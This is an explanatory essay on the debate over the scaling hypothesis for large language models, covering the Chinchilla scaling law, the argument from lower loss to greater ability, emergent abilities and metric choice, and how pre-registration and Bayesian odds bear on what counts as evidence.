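# Believers and Skeptics of the Scaling Hypothesis: How the Debate over Large Models Is Argued and What Counts as Evidence

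## What believers and skeptics of scaling claim

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks become generally intelligent mainly by having more adjustable numbers and training on more data with more computation. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on these numbers instead of on rules written by a programmer. The idea is decades old, but most of the present argument dates from May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a text-predicting network 117 times the size of its predecessor. Believers accept the hypothesis, while skeptics doubt it for a wide range of reasons.

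### Language models, loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. After "the cat jumped on the", a good model assigns much of the probability to words like "table" and almost none to "of".

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. They start out random. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is repeated over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. Developers call this first and broadest stage of training pretraining.

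Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one percent. Researchers prefer to measure loss on text the model has not seen, where memorizing the training data doesn't help. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard language model, this is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

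### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of these quantities. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses to this equation, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they built to test their results:

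L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from seeing only D tokens. The fit determines A, B and the two exponents. Because the terms are added together, enlarging the model without training it on more data does not reduce the third term.

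Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. They found that the printed constants fit those points badly, because the constants had been rounded and the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies those values to four models, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one above, and so a hundred times the compute. The third row uses Chinchilla's own parameter count and amount of training data.

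| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10^19 | 2.627 | |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.173 | 0.454 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 | 0.199 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.886 | 0.088 |

Each hundredfold increase yields less than half the improvement of the one before. The geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 7 percent to 11, then 14, then 15, and E caps it at about 16. Both sides accept that these are diminishing returns in a strict sense, but they disagree over how much a drop in loss from 1.974 to 1.886 matters.

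The last two rows are for models larger than any used in the fit, so they are more useful for showing the shape of the curve than for forecasting a real training run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's errors grew with the gap in compute.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. When 6ND is held constant, loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Because the exponents are nearly equal, the two penalties are nearly equal at that point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters as proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). That power is close to zero, so the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter as budgets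 grow. Earlier practice was far from this ratio. Gopher, a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. "Bigger" in this debate therefore can't mean parameters alone. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget, but many developers deliberately train small models for longer because small models are cheaper to run.

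### Two hypotheses under one name

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin (2024), separates two claims that are often made together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on unseen text keeps falling along a power law as compute grows, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. (In the Chinchilla form, this applies to the part of the loss above E.) The strong scaling hypothesis is that as loss falls, new cognitive abilities appear, and eventually general ones.

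A flattening curve would refute the weak claim, and engineers rely on that claim daily when they test designs on small models before paying for a large one. But the weak claim is about prediction error, so someone can accept every number in the table above and still deny that the fourth model would reason any better than the third. The strong claim is the one people care about, though Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that it is falsifiable as it stands.

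### From Moravec to GPT-3

The strong claim grew out of an argument about hardware. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the computers of the day with animal nervous systems and estimated that the computers were about a million times less powerful. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and thought the shortfall was distorting the whole field by forcing researchers to hunt for clever shortcuts that might not exist.

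A skeptical reply followed within weeks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note bearing the file initials of Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, says there is no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that existing computers might be enough if they were programmed well enough. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy estimated the missing theoretical breakthroughs to be on the order of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

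In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second, and that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. The estimate rested on robot vision programs, which needed about a billion instructions per second to match the human retina, and on the brain being about 100,000 times the retina's size. In an exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson raised what is still the main objection, that if a field lacks knowledge more than it lacks processing power, there is no reason to expect its results to track the hardware (Hanson and Moravec, 1998).

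In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued from the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers who built human knowledge into their systems made early gains and then stalled, and a more general method overtook them by using far more computation. Two such methods, search and learning, seemed to Sutton to scale without limit. The essay does not mention language models.

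GPT-3 supplied the missing case. It had 175 billion parameters, its design was two years old, and its training consisted of next-token prediction on internet text. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples placed in front of it, with no further training. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, drew the strong conclusion. Once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. (Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis" is something else, a view the essay attributes to DeepMind: that people must still invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind, after which each part can scale.)

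### What the skeptics say is missing

Sutton, whose essay believers quote most, is a skeptic of language models. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton granted that they exploit massive computation but also called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", which the essay had warned against. Sutton argued that they learn what a person would say, but have no goal in the world and cannot find out from what happens next that they were wrong. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

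The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that large language models lack symbols (explicit variables and rules that apply to any case) and world models (internal records of what exists and how it changes). He thinks more text won't supply these, so engineers have to combine neural networks with systems that have them.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating skill as evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill at almost any known task. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), Chollet held that language models only seem to reason, by matching problems against the many they have already seen, and that scaling them much further would not let them solve novel ones.

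Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts large neural networks but thinks predicting text is the wrong objective, because text leaves out most of what an animal knows about the physical world. He would rather train networks on video and other sensory data to predict abstract features of what comes next, then use the trained networks for planning.

In the most recent of these statements, *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up". He argues that children and even mice model the world, and act on those models, before or without any language, and that language then amplifies this existing ability. He would keep language models for translating sentences into small probabilistic programs, which would do the reasoning. To show how uneven current systems are, he notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score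 on a hard American high-school mathematics contest in December 2025, but under 75 percent on one for third and fourth graders. Still, he calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", so the essay is more a case for also pursuing another approach than a prediction that scaling will fail.

Some people expect fast progress but doubt that scale explains it. They credit much of the progress to better algorithms, better data and new kinds of training, whose best-known product is reasoning models. One commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* expected general AI soon, but thought it would come from language models finding a dramatically better architecture. The commenter found it odd that so many people were waiting for scale alone to produce general AI.

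Evidence against one of these positions may not count against the others. A language model that learned unfamiliar puzzles as quickly as people do would seriously weaken Chollet's position. It would weaken LeCun's much less if the puzzles were made of text, and it wouldn't count against those who credit algorithms until someone worked out how the model had acquired this ability.

### The argument as it stood in 2023

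Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote *Will scaling work?* (2023) as a dialogue between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. It records the argument as it stood in late 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, and several of its facts are now out of date.

The Skeptic's first objection is that there is too little data. If training an AI to write a scientific paper takes 10^35 operations, which the Skeptic admits is a rough estimate, then at 20 tokens per parameter it also takes about 6 × 10^17 tokens. The Skeptic estimates that about 100,000 times less good text is available. Models could generate their own training material, as game-playing programs do by playing themselves, but a game's result shows which side played better, and nothing comparable checks a new line of reasoning. The Believer answers that judging an argument is easier than producing one, so once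 a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, trainers can reward that success and build on it. The Skeptic replies that nobody has shown reinforcement learning adding to a model's underlying abilities rather than drawing out existing ones, which was a fair description of the public evidence in 2023.

The two characters draw opposite conclusions about generalization from the amount of text models had been trained on by then, which the Skeptic estimates at 20,000 years' worth of human input. The Skeptic argues that if their reasoning is still mediocre after so much text, the models are not generalizing at all. For example, a model that knew the name of Tom Cruise's mother could fail to say who her son was. The Believer is struck that training by such a crude method, largely on junk, works as well as it does, and cites the finding that training on computer code improves reasoning in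 ordinary language. If that finding holds, models learn something general from code that they can also use in language.

The Believer and the Skeptic also disagree about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The Believer points to steady gains across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and to OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance from far smaller models. The Skeptic asks what the tests measure. Many questions on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, test recall, such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real problems in software projects, GPT-4 solved 1.7 percent and Claude 2 solved 4.8 percent. The Skeptic's standard is reasonable, but it also applies to later results. If SWE-bench was the better test of ability in 2023, large gains on it afterwards have to count for the Believer, at least until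 someone shows that they came from something other than scale.

Patel favored the Believer, 70 percent to 30. But the 70 percent was his probability that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would together reach general AI by 2040. Someone who expected most of the progress to come from algorithms could also have thought that likely.

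## The inference from lower prediction error to greater ability

Since scaling laws forecast only loss, anyone who holds the strong scaling hypothesis also needs an argument that better prediction brings better thinking. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* Gwern calls this argument the pretraining thesis. In outline, it runs:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. Human writing carries traces of the knowledge and reasoning that went into it.
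3. Once a model has learned the surface patterns of text, it can gain the last fractions of a bit only by modeling what produced the text, including the writer's reasoning and the world the writer describes.
4. Therefore a good enough predictor must be able to reason.

There is good evidence that loss keeps falling. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, found that the known trend continued over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), welcomed this as rare confirmation from a closed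 laboratory. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The published figures show loss by date rather than by compute, so they don't establish that scale caused the decline.

### What a model learns at each level of loss

Gwern describes the learning process in bits per character, using illustrative figures that come from watching small networks predict text one character at a time. A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2, so a coin-flip guess has a loss of one bit. The natural logarithm gives loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

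A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character. The loss falls to about 5 when the model learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters. Learning words, punctuation and plurals brings it to 3 or 4, though the output is still correctly spelled gibberish. The loss drops below 3 when the model learns associations between words, such as that "Washington" is more likely near "Jefferson". At around 2, the model has begun to use words like "after" to predict who followed whom, and some of its sentences make sense. Between 1 and 2, its writing sounds human for a few sentences at a time.

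The errors that remain after that point are rare. Any reader would notice if "he" replaced "she" in the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things like ice cream." But Gwern calculates that a model that understood pronouns perfectly would beat one that picked them at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. A random choice between two pronouns adds one bit of prediction error, which is 0.014 bits per character when spread over the sentence's 73 characters. The gain would be smaller across a whole corpus, because most sentences offer no such choice. Worse blunders, such as a character who is alive and ten sentences later dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

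Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that everything a model still lacks, from understanding causality to working out the motives of a dozen schemers at a dinner party, must lie in the gap between its loss and that figure. If so, a small reduction in loss could matter a great deal. But the pronoun example also shows how weakly training rewards a model for learning such things. Gwern concedes that there might not be enough text in the world to teach them, or that a model might spend its capacity on absorbing more facts. Researchers also can't inspect the remaining loss to see how much of it comes from missing reasoning. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a model's loss on a given word doesn't show how much of that loss a better model could remove, so researchers have to rely on people's answers to find out.

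Until GPT-3, Gwern had thought the thesis "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, since plenty of methods solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3's developers had worried that a model might lower its loss by learning accidental details of its training text, and they addressed this by testing it on dozens of tasks. One was LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Other researchers had seen a gain of only 1.5 percent on it from doubling model size and concluded that more hardware and data was "not the path forward". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 scored 76 percent without seeing any examples of the task, 8 points above the previous best.

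### Gwern's extrapolation and its units

To estimate how much further loss could fall, Gwern took the trend line fitted to the GPT-3 family, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these. For GPT-3 and for a model with a thousand times its compute, the formula gives:

2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73

2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.24

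The thousandfold increase reduces the loss by 28 percent. Gwern compared these numbers with GPT-2's loss of 3.3, concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved that loss, and asked what another 30 percent reduction would bring.

The halving appears to come from mixing units. Gwern's figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of the model's perplexity, which was about 10. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.) The GPT-3 line continues a trend from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which defines loss in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. The paper's separate formula for loss as a function of model size also gives 2.30 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. The fall from 2.30 to 1.73 is a quarter. Even this is approximate,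 because the two models' losses come from different collections of text.

The correction helps the believers, because if a drop of a quarter was enough to turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, the 28 percent drop that Gwern projected would be another step of about the same size, not a smaller one. That step would still require a thousand times the compute. The formula also has no floor, so it must fail somewhere before loss reaches zero, as Kaplan and colleagues say of all such trends. The calculation doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, which is what people most want to know, and Gwern's own answer to that question was "I don't know."

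### Humans are poor predictors of text

Gwern also guessed, with many caveats, that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, and that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times its compute. Experiments have since suggested that models predict better than people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people guessed the next token in passages of web text, seeing the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the average player was right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 scored 56 percent, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Seven people who played for about five hours did no better than the rest. Some of the gap came from the odd fragments that models use as tokens, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

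Loss depends on the probability given to each option, not just on the top guess, so a second experiment asked 54 people how likely each of two candidate tokens was to be the real one. By this estimate, people again did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This evidence is weaker because people are bad at stating probabilities and some participants found the scoring hard to follow.

Joar Skalse (2023), in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, used the finding against the pretraining argument. If GPT-3, GPT-2 and even GPT-1 predicted words better than people but answered questions much worse, then human-level prediction doesn't bring human-level ability. (The published experiments did not include GPT-1, though they did include models of about its size.)

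A good objection to Gwern's use of human prediction error as a finish line is that an average over all tokens rewards knowing how often a rare surname appears as well as knowing what follows from an argument, so a model can win overall by being far enough ahead on surnames. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues similarly that models may beat people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. These objections don't refute the claim that the last fractions of a bit require reasoning, but they imply that those fractions lie below the average human error, where there is no human score to use as a target.

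Skalse considers two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that a model that predicted text as well as possible would contain the machinery for nearly every intelligent task, even if engineers had to extract it. Skalse replies that predicting the wording of research papers is a different activity from doing research, and that people have often wrongly assumed that a machine with one ability must have another. For example, many thought a program that beat every human at chess would need abstract concepts such as control of the center, but searching through possible moves was enough.

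Alternatively, the believer could say that the limit of prediction is so far above human level that a model near it could answer any question. But a program that merely stored its training text would also approach perfect prediction if it had unlimited text, and nobody would expect that to produce general AI. As Skalse rightly argues, the believer therefore has to show that language models get close enough to the limit with an amount of data and compute that people can supply. The dispute is then about how fast prediction improves as data and compute increase. The model that Pachocki credits with groundbreaking mathematics is a strong counterexample to the suspicion that text prediction does not bring models close to doing research. Such models are also trained in other ways, but Pachocki thinks those methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

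### Did GPT-3 get smarter or just fail less often?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had made the point about rates two years earlier, in the draft *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). nostalgebraist accepts that loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor would have a large fraction of all human abilities, but disputes that models get smarter fast enough to matter. The scaling laws are important news if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but not if it takes 10^100 times. The abilities people care about might all depend on a final reduction in loss too small for any ordinary test set to detect.

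Believers answered that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had shown this. Most of the evidence came from prompts, and a larger model may score higher on a prompt because it is better at inferring what the tester wants. GPT-3 translated French better after seeing some solved examples, but it had surely not learned French from them. Later experiments suggested that the examples mainly indicated the task to a model that could already translate. On most tasks, GPT-3 also did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. After reading tens of thousands of samples from models of increasing size, nostalgebraist saw the same senseless failures in the larger models, but less often. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, for example, Dumbledore dies and later appears in the hospital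 wing.

The resulting prediction was that larger models would be useful but "banal", and would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their text would sound more and more like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weaker at it than at their other skills, and "little will come of it".

The draft's forecast that models would make little progress in abstract reasoning has held up poorly. When the draft came out in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it and had added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, in which some abilities seemed to appear suddenly at about 100 billion parameters. Models have since produced new mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast. Later models were also trained in ways the draft did not consider, so the failure counts more heavily against the forecast than against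 the criticism of prompt-based tests.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The BIG-Bench jumps belong to a wider pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a typical graph, the score stays at the level of random guessing over a range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. Overall loss falls smoothly over the same range. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 abilities on Wei, Tay and colleagues' list.

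According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps appear because researchers use nonlinear or discontinuous measures, which make smooth improvement look sudden. Suppose, for example, that the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the tester gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the expected score is p^5. If the tester counts wrong digits, the expected count is 5(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The last column of the table applies the first rule to a 100-step task, in which any mistake means failure.

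| Chance of getting each step right | Average wrong digits out of 5 | Chance that all 5 digits are right | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 99.5% | 90% |

The scores on the right can jump without any sudden change inside the model. nostalgebraist found a real case of this. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters name George Washington as every president, while models with 3 billion get the order of presidents right. nostalgebraist used a different prompt and looked at how highly each model ranked the right name, not only at its first guess. Small models often had the right president in their top ten.

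Still, a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and someone who wants a proof needs every step to hold. On the 100-step task nearly the whole change from hopeless to dependable happens between 90 and 99.9 percent, where the average number of wrong digits has almost stopped moving. This also weakens nostalgebraist's contrast between getting smarter and failing less often, because a model that fails rarely enough can finish work that no earlier model could. (Real models can sometimes catch their own mistakes, which makes the curve less steep.)

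Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after loss had fallen below a threshold. They therefore define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also finds abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, although these include word length and vocabulary, which are far removed from reasoning.

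### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

A curve, whether sharp or smooth, is useful for forecasting only if someone can predict where it will rise, and the record of such predictions is poor. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data on how task scores change with loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. On other tasks, scores jump, fall with scale, or fall and then recover. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies this variety as a major obstacle and tries to get around it by not assuming a fixed formula for the curve.

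Forecasts of task scores carry over errors from the loss measurements and add their own. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models, starting at 4 million parameters, under many different training settings. When they tried only 4 settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law.

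The same paper relies on a result that is much better for the believers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. This is about the strongest support for inferring ability from loss, because it makes no difference how the developers lowered the loss. But as Lourie and colleagues point out, the abilities that go with a given loss can still be hard to know in advance.

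The condition about data matters for Pachocki's proposal that AI developers use loss as a common measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one such measure. But developers train on different data, so two companies' models could have equal losses and unequal abilities. Ability can also rise without a drop in loss. Pachocki reports that letting a model reason in writing does not lower its perplexity, yet reasoning models solve many of their hardest problems this way. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Gwern could not give such a threshold in 2020, but Pachocki's prediction doesn't specify which capabilities would count.

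## The pre-registration problem

Pachocki's forecast of unspecified "transformative capabilities" will be hard to score, because almost any new ability could count as a success. Much of the debate has this defect, since believers and skeptics tend to interpret results they already know and can usually find an interpretation that suits their side. Experimental scientists guard against this with pre-registration, which means publishing a prediction, its test and its scoring rule before anyone can know the result.

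### Odds before and after the fact

Suppose a believer gives a 70 percent chance that some model will pass a named test by a certain date, and a skeptic gives 5 percent. A pass is then 0.70/0.05 = 14 times as likely on the believer's view as on the skeptic's. If the model passes, readers should use Bayes' rule and multiply their prior odds in favor of the believer by 14. A reader who was undecided, at 1 to 1, moves to 14 to 1, or 93 percent. A reader who thought the skeptic was ten times as likely to be right moves to 14 to 10, or 58 percent.

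If no model passes, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3 to 1 in the skeptic's favor, and the undecided reader's confidence in the believer falls to 24 percent. A failure changes readers' confidence less than a pass would because the believer gave failure a 30 percent chance, while the skeptic gave a pass only 5 percent.

Suppose nobody named a test in advance, and the believer looks through the results of 50 tests and announces one that a model passed. On the skeptic's view, the model had only a 5 percent chance of passing each test, but the chance of at least one pass in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent, so finding one is almost no evidence. A skeptic looking for a failure can find one the same way, in even fewer tests.

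| Tests searched | Shift toward the believer from one reported pass | Shift toward the skeptic from one reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.00 to 1 |

These figures assume that every test has the same 70 and 5 percent chances and that the results are independent. Real tests overlap, so the ratios would fall more slowly. A report of all 50 results would be very strong evidence, since the believer expects about 35 passes and the skeptic two or three. Picking one result to report weakens the evidence, and readers rarely know how many others the person looked at.

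Explanations given after a result can also weaken it as evidence. A believer may explain a failure by saying that the model was still too small, and a skeptic may explain a pass by saying that the test never required reasoning. Each decides only after seeing the result that their view implied it. If both views made the result nearly certain, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result gives people on either side little reason to change their minds.

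The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long dispute over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory's makers already knew it. Some philosophers think the order makes no difference in itself. The calculation above doesn't depend on who is right. An old result can still count as evidence if the theory fixed its probability without using that result. For example, the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to smaller models implied a loss for GPT-3, and the match would have been good evidence even if someone had done the arithmetic a year late, but no such formula existed for GPT-3's abilities.

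### What anyone had predicted about GPT-3

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern challenged people who were still sure that general AI was decades away to say whether they had predicted abilities like GPT-3's "in writing". Gwern also asked them, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" and how the world would look different if such systems were not on a path to success. Experts had routinely said in the mid-2010s that brute force could not work, and Gwern knew of few who had since admitted they were wrong.

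These are the right questions, but the believers could not have answered them either. Gwern asks in the same essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and replies, "Not that I know of." Gwern had expected a smaller model and thought that the curves might already be bending. A few researchers, such as Moravec and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, had long believed that large networks would work, but this was not a prediction of which tasks a network of GPT-3's size could do. GPT-3 was evidence against people who had said that bigger networks would soon stop improving. Otherwise, neither side had written down a probability, so we cannot calculate a ratio.

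One prediction in the essay comes close to the standard. Judging by eye from the published graphs, Gwern expected many benchmarks like WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, to "fall" by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. The prediction names a task and a model size, but not the score that would count as falling. Developers of leading models have also mostly stopped publishing parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell when a model has reached that size.

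A year later, GPT-3 became a test case in an online debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expects measurable quantities such as revenue and benchmark scores to change fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expects the abilities that matter to arrive in jumps. Christiano thought GPT-3 fit his view much better than Yudkowsky's. One reader supported him with a chart of prediction error on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend, which the reader considered a jump but not a shocking one.

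Gwern replied that the chart measured the wrong thing, because an error of 0.80 bits per character doesn't explain why a model at that level is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Gwern imagined asking a trend-follower at what level a model could hack computers, or which ability would appear next, and being told only that lines go straight. Gwern also asked whether anyone had written in 2018 that models would start learning new tasks from a few examples somewhere above 1.5 billion parameters. The reader knew of nobody who had, but said that this was a far more specific question than whether GPT-3's measured performance was on trend.

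Yudkowsky said he had trouble betting with Christiano partly because the milestones that shocked him were very hard to define beforehand, though easy to recognize afterwards. Christiano offered to forecast revenue or any existing benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to propose something else if those were the wrong measures. If Yudkowsky couldn't, Christiano doubted that they had a real disagreement to test.

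So GPT-3 was roughly on trend when measured by loss, but its ability to learn from examples broke from the trend. One participant suggested that both could be true because an ability such as arithmetic may rise along a continuous curve as models grow, while developers enlarge models in big steps, and a single step can land halfway up the curve. This is plausible, but because nobody had chosen the metric in advance, the episode could not show which of the two men was right.

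The participants also disagreed about what the lack of predictions meant. One argued that it counts against a theory only if the theory's supporters were trying to make predictions. Another replied that a method for forecasting abilities from scale would be so valuable that if nobody was using one, probably nobody had one. The second argument is better, although the participant who made it acknowledged that OpenAI's decision to pay for GPT-3 was itself a rough prediction.

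### Moving goalposts

Skeptics have often responded to a solved task by naming a new one. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives familiar examples. Chess was treated as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it counted for less. In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart, but this got little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine real intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition. In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) describe repeatedly revising hypotheses in this way as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

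The charge of moving the goalposts is sometimes unfair. Gonçalves (2025) points out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that critics attacked the Turing test for decades before machines could pass it, though he thinks most of their criticisms were wrong. Someone who always thought that fooling a judge proves little hasn't moved the goalposts by saying so now. Skeptics as a group can also appear to retreat when no individual has changed position. One person says that chess requires intelligence, another says that translation does, and both may keep their view. A fair accusation has to name a person and cite two conflicting statements that person made.

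Skeptics can have good reasons to replace a test, as when chess turned out to need only search. But a skeptic who gave a model a 5 percent chance of passing has to accept the 14-to-1 shift when it passes, even if the next test is much better. People who build hard exams often throw out any question that current models can answer, to leave room to measure later progress. Low scores at launch are then no evidence for the skeptic, because the builders kept only the questions that models failed.

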